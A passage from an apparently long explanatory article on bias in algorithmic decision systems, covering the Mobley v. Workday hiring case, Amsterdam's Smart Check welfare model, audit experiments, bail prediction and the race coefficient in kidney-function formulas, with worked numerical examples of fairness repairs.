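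The order describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics. Workday told the court that the feature only connects to other companies' products. Either way, the pymetrics study contains no data on Workday's own scores, so it is not evidence for or against Mobley.

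Judge Rita Lin had earlier allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers delegate part of their hiring to Workday, which takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Under this theory, if an employer sets all the criteria itself and the software only applies them, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet would be.

This limit weakens the evidence from Mobley's allegation that rejections often came within minutes. A quick rejection suggests that nobody read the application, but an employer's own fixed rule, such as requiring a licence, can reject someone as quickly as a score can.

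On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, so other people could be told about the case and choose to join. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application without recommending it, and either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically. The standard at this stage is low, roughly whether the allegations are plausible.

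The 1.1 billion rejected applications often mentioned in press reports is Workday's estimate of all the applications rejected through its software in the period. Workday used the figure to argue that the collective was too big. The District Court noted in its order that the estimate does not apply the limits in the collective's definition. It includes applications that no AI feature processed.

### The rulings and filings of 2026

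In March 2026 the court let the disparate-impact claims proceed (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). At the end of May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs the results.

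On 22 June, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law does not cover applicants outside the state who seek jobs elsewhere. She found it sufficient that Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software screened her out because of patterns in her work history caused by medical leave and treatment, HR Dive reports. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She also dismissed a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same procedures in its own hiring. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact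 claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs now want to make the case a class action, which would include everyone affected unless they opted out. On 10 November 2026, Workday filed its opposition and a motion to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to both filings, quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. It adds that the three features at issue came from two different companies, were trained on different data, and work only if an employer switches them on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave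 no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also argues from the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a long run of rejections as proof. If each application had a 5% chance of success, about 6,000 in every million people who made 100 applications would fail every time. But the comparison doesn't show that the software had no effect. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so rejections would dominate their declarations whether or not the AI made them more likely. A useful comparison would need data on all the applicants to each set of employers, including their ages.

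Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her rulings may depend largely on whether the tools work similarly enough across employers to be judged together. In 2025 she wrote that nearly every large disparate-impact case includes some units with little or no disparity, and that this does not defeat a claim if statistics can prove the net effect of a common policy.

The pymetrics figures suggest that this approach could also hurt plaintiffs. A plaintiff who had to prove the net effect of all the pymetrics models would have a ratio of 0.90, although the gap would be statistically significant with so many applications. If the plaintiff instead challenged a single failing position, the ratio would be below 0.8, but the plaintiff could represent only the people who applied for that job.

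### When a person looks at the failures

Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. If they read every application with care, a poor score would be only one of several things they considered. The pymetrics positions received an average of 2,404 applications each, of which about 1,000 failed. At two minutes per application, one recruiter would need about 33 hours to read the failed ones for each position. An employer could do this, but it bought the software largely to avoid that work.

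Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers are very likely to reject an applicant whom pymetrics does not recommend, but they had no data on employers' decisions. Other evidence is patchy. Sellers cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé help. Half of the employers surveyed said their tools automatically reject "up to 50%" of applications before a person sees them, a range that would include an employer that automatically rejects 2%.

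Where there are fewer applicants, a low rank seriously hurts an applicant's chances, but people do sometimes overrule it. Fabris and colleagues, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found that reviewers short-listed between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking.

Studies disagree about whether reviewers improve on the score. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Cowgill and by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates. If those findings hold, a recruiter who overrules the algorithm may do harm. But Bursell and Roumbanis found that people who judged applicants with the help of algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who judged without them. In the hospital that used Optum's score, doctors could correct its racial bias but corrected very little of it.

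The effect of human review depends on which applications the reviewers read. At the call centre in the earlier example, 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women passed the screen, a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who read only those 102 applications can't help any of the 98 people who failed, however fair they are. If they also read the failed applications and pass a quarter of those from each sex, the totals rise to 70 men and about 56 women, and the ratio rises to 0.81. But if the recruiters prefer men, and pass 30% of the men who failed and only 10% of the women, the ratio falls to 0.66, which is lower than with the software alone.

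## Attempts at repair, and the comparison with human decision-makers

Adding a human reviewer is not a dependable repair, because a reviewer can widen a gap between groups as well as narrow it. Other repairs change what the selector sees, which features a model uses, or how a developer fits the model. The oldest of these is hiding applicants' names.

### Anonymous applications

After finding that medical schools penalised non-European surnames, McManus and colleagues called for anonymous application forms. *Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications* (Lumb and Vail, 2000) describes a trial of such forms at the Leeds medical school, on 2,047 applications for entry in 1998. A clerk went over every name and reference to nationality with a red marker pen. The words stayed legible on the marked form but not on a photocopy. One admissions tutor scored the marked form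 out of 20, and a different tutor scored the photocopy.

Applicants with European names averaged 29.2 points out of 40, and those with non-European names averaged between 27 and 28. That gap affected many people because the cutoff for an interview or offer was 31 or 32 points, close to the most common scores. But applicants with non-European names scored no better on anonymous copies than on copies that showed their names.

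The forms were not really anonymous, which was part of the trouble. A name could appear up to 15 times, and even after every mention was removed, the tutors identified 29% of the applicants from ethnic minorities as such. One tutor identified nearly half. The clues included cultural activities mentioned in personal statements and exams taken in Asian languages. *Gender bias in academic medicine*, a résumé study in Ireland, describes similar clues, such as an applicant having captained a team in camogie, a women's sport.

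Leaks can't be the whole explanation, because applicants whose background the tutors did not recognise gained nothing from anonymity either. Lumb and Vail infer that the lower scores at Leeds did not come from tutors reacting to names. They may be right, but the tutors, including Lumb, knew about the study and may have read the open forms more carefully because they were being checked for racial bias. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what anonymity would do when selectors don't know they are being checked. Lumb and Vail also point out that more thorough anonymisation would delete the cultural activities themselves, which earn marks.

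### What it costs to remove proxies

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination* that banning the obvious proxies only pushes a model towards slightly less obvious or less accurate ones. If race predicts the target and the model can't use race or hairstyle, it may use the hair products people buy or the shows they watch on Netflix.

One way to stop this is to permit only approved features. American health insurers covered by the Affordable Care Act may vary their prices only by the number of people insured, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that such a short list would give machine learning almost no advantage over traditional statistics.

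Removing a single proxy can discard useful information, depending on why the proxy predicts the outcome. The invented lender's model matched 59% of the old decisions when it used applicants' area. Without area, its most accurate option is to reject everyone, which would match 55%. The lender loses no useful information in that four-point drop, because area predicted approval only through its unequal treatment of the two groups. Deleting distance from the call centre's model would remove useful information, since long commutes may make people quit.

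Companies that sell hiring software often say that reducing disparities lowers accuracy only slightly, according to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible when several features predict the same thing. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a résumé screener that rewards the word "lacrosse", which mostly helps affluent white men. If the developer forbids the word, the model may use "sport" or "team" instead, which could predict teamwork just as well and be more evenly distributed across groups.

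Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested how much this kind of repair can achieve on the old census data, treating an income above $50,000 as a pass. The method replaces a person's protected characteristics and close proxies with those of the favoured group and scores the person again. Correcting the decisions that changed raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to the legal threshold, because features such as education and weekly hours still carried information about group membership. (The starting gap was very large. In these data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes.)

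Removing proxies can even backfire when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) argues this with a mathematical model of a decision-maker with mistaken beliefs about a group. Suppose a manager wrongly thinks that people from one district never stay long. A prediction that uses the district could correct the manager. If the developer removes the district, the prediction no longer reflects it, and the manager may fall back on the prejudice.

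### Estimating with race, then averaging it out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes keeping the contested features but removing the part of their weight that comes from the protected characteristic. The developer first fits the model with race included, so that the other features don't stand in for it. When scoring people, the developer then gives everyone the average value for race.

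The call centre's original formula deducted 0.5 months for each mile, and the deduction fell to 0.3 when race was included. Suppose that half of its past workers belonged to each of two groups, that they lived 10 miles away on average, and that the full formula is

months = 4 + (2 × years) + (0.1 × typing mark) − (0.3 × miles) − (4 × group)

where group is 1 for members of group two and 0 for everyone else. The average value of group is 0.5, so the company deducts two months from everybody:

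months = 2 + (2 × years) + (0.1 × typing mark) − (0.3 × miles)

Ana's prediction rises from 11 months to 11.4, whichever group she belongs to. She still misses the cut-off of 12. The prediction rises by two months for someone who lives 20 miles away and falls by two months for someone who lives next door.

If group two lives eight miles further away on average and the groups are otherwise alike, the original formula puts group two four months behind on average, and the new one reduces the gap to 2.4 months. Deleting distance would close the gap, but the formula would then ignore any effect that commuting itself has on turnover. Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from an American programme that picks out unemployed people for extra help, and found that it preserved accuracy better than restricting the contested features.

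*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applied the idea to bail in New York City. Its "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm averages race out in the same way. In its "minorities-as-whites" algorithm, the developer fits the model to white defendants only and uses it for everyone. Both algorithms would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants in jail compared with commonly used algorithms, all of which leave race out.

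Averaging out race doesn't correct a badly chosen target. A formula that predicts medical costs will still predict costs afterwards, and only changing the target, as in the Optum case, solves that. The method also requires data on race, which many organisations don't collect. There is also a legal worry, described in the law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms*, that taking race into account to prevent bias could itself count as intentional discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that their algorithms respect equal protection because the final prediction does not depend on the race of the person being scored.

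### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. The call centre's screen passed 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. Suppose another formula replaces eight of those men with eight women, so that 52 men and 50 women pass. If five people in each group of eight would have stayed a year, the two formulas are equally accurate, but the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.96.

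American lawyers call the second formula a less discriminatory alternative, and a plaintiff who can produce one may win even if the employer has justified the first. Developers can look for such alternatives by building many models and comparing them. Pymetrics ran such a search before each launch, though dozens of its positions still showed adverse impact in use. The more models a developer tries on the same test data, the more likely it is that the chosen model's good ratio is partly luck.

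Prince and Schwarcz doubt that plaintiffs will benefit, because the employer's model already predicts its target very well and an outsider has no obvious way to propose a better one. The Brookings paper predicts that software will make it easy to search for a less discriminatory model, so an employer that never searched may seem to be keeping a disparity it could have avoided. Both could be right, since the vendor has the data to run a search and the rejected applicant usually doesn't.

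People also disagree about how much accuracy an employer or lender must give up for fairness. Sharma notes the argument that a company need not adopt an alternative that fails its "business objective", however the company defines that. On the strictest reading, a model that is 0.1 percentage points less accurate would not count as an alternative, however much fairer it was. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* discusses selecting the model with the lowest average proxy power from a set of competing models. Somebody would still have to decide how close in accuracy those models must be.

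### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these repairs on Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it and published their findings in June 2025. The fullest account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's copy of the MIT Technology Review article.

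The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers chose which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city planned to have the model choose the applications instead, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

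The developers took many precautions. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. It used 15 features, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one official would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also carried out data-protection and human-rights assessments, and the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection bodies approved the project.

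The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its objections led the city to cut the number of features and drop age. But in March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment should stop because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought scoring everybody was disproportionate.

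### The first bias, and the reweighting

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on real applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For each group, the city measured the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures for the original model.

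| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. In the dispute over COMPAS, too, the conclusion depended on which measure of fairness was used. On the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

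The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

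weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

Suppose a city has 500 Western and 500 non-Western cases, and investigators found problems in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. Half of all cases are non-Western, half have problems, and 30% are both, so a non-Western case with a problem gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3, or 0.83. A Western case with a problem gets 0.25 / 0.2, or 1.25. For cases without problems, the weights are 1.25 for non-Western cases and 0.83 for Western ones. In the weighted data, half of each group has problems, so a model fitted to them is less likely to use nationality, or a proxy for it, to predict problems.

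Amsterdam changed its weights in this direction, and Western and non-Western applicants became almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal tests suggested the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened, as did a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents, which the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might now be fair to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women.

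Ionescu and colleagues found a similar transfer of errors in simulations of a medical test. In one set, a minority group had an illness rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more sick people in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases. The effect on people depends on what the score is for. A missed case can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a welfare applicant whom the model overlooks avoids an investigation.

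### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If its scores were accurate for the training data and only the mix of cases changed, that score would mean a real probability of about 9% that a case warranted investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

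The bias had changed direction, which made it more puzzling. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had found the same pattern among its caseworkers. Investigators decided which flags were wrong, so their judgement may have shaped the result, but nobody has established the cause.

Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, it would have wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, and women 22% more often than men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of all applicants, the same relative gap would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Lighthouse Reports gives no significance test for the reversal.

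In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the city and its critics concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on the project from the start, concluded that the city should not use AI to assess welfare applicants. He thought it might have been a mistake to begin with such a complicated system.

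De Zwart thinks no refinement would have helped, because the city should not have been predicting citizens' behaviour from other people's past. He asks why the city doesn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council would rather the city had dealt with low benefits and its own distrust of recipients. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, worries that the protocols obscured a political question about when profiling is justified.

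Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to its caseworkers when it stopped the pilot. The city's own analysis had found those caseworkers to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, so he thinks stopping the pilot avoided the problem instead of solving it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The pilot served its purpose by exposing a poor model after 1,600 applications rather than after years of use. This justifies the testing, but not confidence in the earlier precautions, which had all suggested that the model was ready. De Zwart's objection would apply even if the pilot had gone well. Berkers is right that nobody can judge the decision to stop without knowing how well the caseworkers perform.

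### How employers treat identical applicants

In the largest American test of discrimination by employers, Kline, Rose and Walters sent out 83,000 invented applications. They assigned the names at random, so applicants with distinctively Black and distinctively white names were equally qualified on average. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%.

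That is an impact ratio of about 0.92, which would comfortably pass the four-fifths test. It is not comparable to the 0.90 for Black applicants across all pymetrics positions, because the real people who applied through pymetrics may have differed in ways that matter for the job. In the experiment, the names caused the whole gap.

Here too, the average hides large differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. As Walters has argued in related work, an average for the whole market gives regulators little guidance about which employers to investigate.

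The experiment covered only the first reply to applications for entry-level jobs, so it can't show who would have been hired. It also doesn't isolate human prejudice, because large companies often use screening software and an outsider who gets no reply can't tell whether a recruiter or a program was responsible.

### An algorithm against résumé screeners

Cowgill compared a model with human screeners at a company hiring software engineers. The model, trained on earlier applicants, picked out promising résumés. Cowgill randomly chose some of these applicants to automatically receive an interview and left the rest to the company's usual screeners. The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those hired were also more productive.

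The gains came mostly from unconventional candidates, such as people without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. The St George's program was also trained on human decisions, but it copied the humans' bias. Cowgill's explanation for the gains is that the company's screeners were inconsistent. They undervalued graduates of ordinary universities but interviewed some of them anyway, and the records showed how well those people had done. If the screeners had rejected all of them, the program would have had no such records to learn from. The choice of target also matters, since St George's program predicted whom the panel would choose to interview, while Cowgill's predicted how candidates would do later.

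People still judge who passes an interview, and the experiment involved one employer and one kind of job. It shows that a model can correct screeners' bias under favourable conditions, but employers rarely check whether their own records meet those conditions.

### An algorithm against judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, using records of about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict this, and compared decisions based on its predictions with the judges' decisions.

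If a model recommends releasing a defendant whom a judge jailed, nobody can check the recommendation, because nobody knows what that defendant would have done. The researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. They had the model choose additional defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare the two sets of decisions using only people whose behaviour was on record.

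In the researchers' main simulation, using the model could have cut failures to return to court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or let the city jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. They also found that the city could have made these gains while reducing racial disparities. The judges made their largest mistakes with the riskiest defendants, many of whom they released.

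This is strong evidence that judges predict badly. But it is a simulation, and real judges would be free to ignore the model, as the doctors were with Optum's score. The two "up to" figures are alternatives, so a city could not have the maximum of both. Judges may also have reasonable aims that the model does not include, such as keeping a parent with young children out of jail, although the researchers tested several other aims and still found gains.

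Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, algorithms always reduce discrimination compared with having people make every decision. They present this as a baseline and say that anyone who reaches a different conclusion must change at least one assumption. Two cases from earlier sections suggest which assumptions to question first, because Optum's developers predicted the wrong quantity and Rotterdam trained its model on people it had chosen to suspect.

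### Whether bias in an algorithm is easier to correct

Even if algorithms and people were equally biased, there would be an argument for preferring algorithms, because their bias is easier to find. At St George's, Collier saw the penalty as soon as a junior administrator changed two answers on a form. Detecting the same thing in human recruiters took tens of thousands of fake applications. Sending fake applications can also be risky. In 1993, Aneez Esmail and Sam Everington sent 46 made-up CVs to British hospitals to test for discrimination against doctors with Asian names, and they were arrested and charged with making fraudulent applications, according to The BMJ.

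An algorithm is also easier to change than people are. Amsterdam's developers changed how every future applicant would be treated by adjusting some weights. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, told MIT Technology Review that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and asked why we hold algorithms to a higher standard than people.

One reply is that an algorithm applies its bias uniformly, so employers that share it can all reject the same applicant. But uniformity also lets a single correction help everyone, so it is a disadvantage mainly when nobody finds the fault.

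That makes secrecy the more serious objection. Collier could test the St George's program only because he worked there. Amsterdam handed over its code at once, but Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring tools. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a study which found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted one, and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. Employers with bad results may not publish them.

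Galdón-Clavell's own audit shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of software from those of the people using it. Barcelona's public employment agency shortlists candidates with a search platform called TalentClue. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the women's impact ratio was 0.786. The vendor would not disclose how the platform ranks people, even to the agency, and the agency's staff kept no record of which keywords they searched for or why they chose one candidate over another. As a result, neither the platform's rankings nor the staff's decisions could be given the kind of test that Collier ran.

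Finding a bias doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Amsterdam has known since its tests of Smart Check that its caseworkers wrongly flag some groups more than others. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

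## Whether a simpler model is a smaller risk

Harry Bodaar thought Amsterdam might have been wrong to begin with such a complicated system, and many people would assume that a simpler one is safer. The table puts the main cases in rough order from a single rule to large trained models, with two very simple systems added at the top. (The order is approximate because several of the owners never published their full designs.)

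| System | Type | Decision | People affected | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup's application software | One alleged rule about age | Who can get a tutoring job | More than 200 rejected | An applicant reapplied with a later birth date |
| Kidney-function formula | Formula with four features | When transplant waiting time starts | 21,119 waiting times corrected | Students and activists objected to a published factor |
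| St George's program | Handwritten points rules | Who gets a medical-school interview | Up to 60 refused a year | Staff read the rules, and Collier saw two answers changed |
| Fraudescorekaart | Points in a spreadsheet | Whom to check for welfare fraud | Hundreds of thousands scored | Journalists examined its weights |
| COMPAS | Secret formula using a questionnaire | Release and sentencing | 1,154 Black and white defendants flagged in Broward County without a new arrest | Journalists matched scores to arrests |
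| Optum's health score | Statistical score from insurance claims | Who gets extra care | About 200 million people a year scored by tools of this kind | Researchers compared scores with patients' health |
| Amazon's résumé tool | 500 models weighing 50,000 terms | Whom recruiters might contact | Unknown | Amazon noticed it |
| Smart Check | Readable trained model with 15 features | Whose welfare application to investigate | Nearly 1,600 scored in the pilot | The city ran tests |
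| pymetrics | Trained classifiers using game results | Whom to recommend for a job | 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have passed at the top group's rate | Researchers tested each position separately |
| Rotterdam's fraud score | 500 decision trees with 315 features | Whom to investigate | About 30,000 ranked | Auditors criticised it, and journalists obtained the model |

The harm doesn't grow steadily down the table. A spreadsheet scored hundreds of thousands of people, while Amazon's 500 models may not have kept anyone from getting a job. But these figures measure different things, and the table includes only systems in which somebody discovered a fault. Faults are probably easier to discover in simple systems, so the table may contain too many simple systems. It is enough to show that simple systems can do considerable harm, but not that they do more harm than flexible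 ones.

### A rule about age

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, which excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. One woman applied with her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent identical information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, Legal Dive reports.

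The company denied the allegations but settled for $365,000, or less than $1,825 for each person rejected. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, it must invite the rejected applicants to an interview, and it must not ask anyone's date of birth before making a job offer.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, describes the software as "AI-aided", but comparing a birth date with a cut-off requires no training data. The alleged rule discriminated directly by age, without a proxy, and also by sex, since a man of 57 could pass but a woman of the same age could not.

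### A factor for race in a kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, which measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, give the formula that American researchers published in 2009. For a man with more than 79.6 micromoles of creatinine per litre of blood, it is

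rate = 141 × (creatinine / 79.6)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

If the patient was Black, the formula then multiplied the result by 1.159.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 308, the formula gives a rate of 18 millilitres a minute if he is not Black and about 21 if he is. (A healthy young adult's rate is above 90.) Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, a briefing for the American transplant network's board, explains that patients on the kidney list start to accrue waiting time when their rate is 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis, and that people who have waited longer generally get a kidney sooner. Before dialysis, this man would accrue time only if he were not Black. A Black patient's rate before the multiplication had to fall to 17.3 to reach that threshold.

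The factor came from data in the 2009 study, where Black people had a measured filtration rate 15.9% higher, on average, than other people with the same creatinine level, age and sex. A 1999 formula with a similar factor was based on a study of 1,628 patients in which staff decided who was Black, probably by looking at the patients' skin. Its developers supported the factor by citing evidence that Black people have more muscle on average, but Mohottige and colleagues consider that evidence badly flawed.

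Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. According to Mohottige and colleagues' account of the study, these patients' estimated filtration rates would have reached the transplant threshold 1.9 years sooner without the coefficient.

### Giving back the waiting time

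In 2021, after comparing 26 approaches, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula fitted without race. The transplant network banned formulas with a race term from July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost, so the network later ordered transplant programmes to search their Black patients' old test results and correct their waiting times. Programmes had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to do this, according to UNOS's *Implementation notice*. In Poff's example, a patient with a recorded rate of 22 would have had a rate of 19 without the factor, and so could count waiting time from the date of that test.

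By June 2025, the programmes had corrected 21,119 waiting times by a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates didn't change significantly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the people with corrected times received a kidney during the study, though many of them would presumably have received one eventually without the correction.

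Most Black candidates got no correction. Some had learned that they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to use as evidence. Others no longer had the records of their earlier tests. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre lacked the laboratory records they needed.

### Whether the new formula is better

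Williams (2023) argues in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* that the task force made a mistake. The factor was meant to give people with the same true filtration rate the same estimate, whatever their race. By the figures Williams uses, the 2009 formula overestimated the rate by 3.7 in Black patients and by 0.5 in everyone else. The 2021 formula underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in everyone else, so the difference between the groups grew from 3.2 to 7.5. The average error for Black patients is about as large as before, but it now tends to bring treatment forward instead of delaying it.

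Much of the argument is about muscle. Williams cites a national survey in which Black Americans had 11% more muscle on average than White Americans, and thinks this explains their higher creatinine. Mohottige and colleagues object that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and point out that the formula performed worse with the race factor in several African populations. That shouldn't happen if the factor reflects something Black people have in common. Williams replies that people in those populations have less muscle than Black Americans. If so, the factor described Black Americans on average, and a doctor who could measure a patient's muscle would have had less need of it.

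The other evidence is mixed. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, reviewed 12 studies and found that creatinine formulas with a race term tended to overestimate Black patients' rates, but results varied greatly between studies. An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found that the 2021 creatinine formula was less accurate for Black people than for White people, and that dropping the race term from the older formula did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black people. It also found that the error in creatinine formulas changes with the severity of the disease, so an average over all patients can't show how far off an estimate is near the transplant threshold. According to *CYSTATIN C*, Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still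 supports the 2009 formula without the race term.

A different blood marker, cystatin C, may make the dispute unnecessary. In Yan and colleagues' pooled results, formulas that used it alone were off by an average of only 0.5 for Black patients and 0.1 for others. The choice of marker affects many diagnoses. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) compared two estimates in an American survey, one based on creatinine and cystatin C and the other on creatinine alone. Switching from the first to the second moved 25% of Black participants and about 13% of the others to a worse stage of kidney disease.

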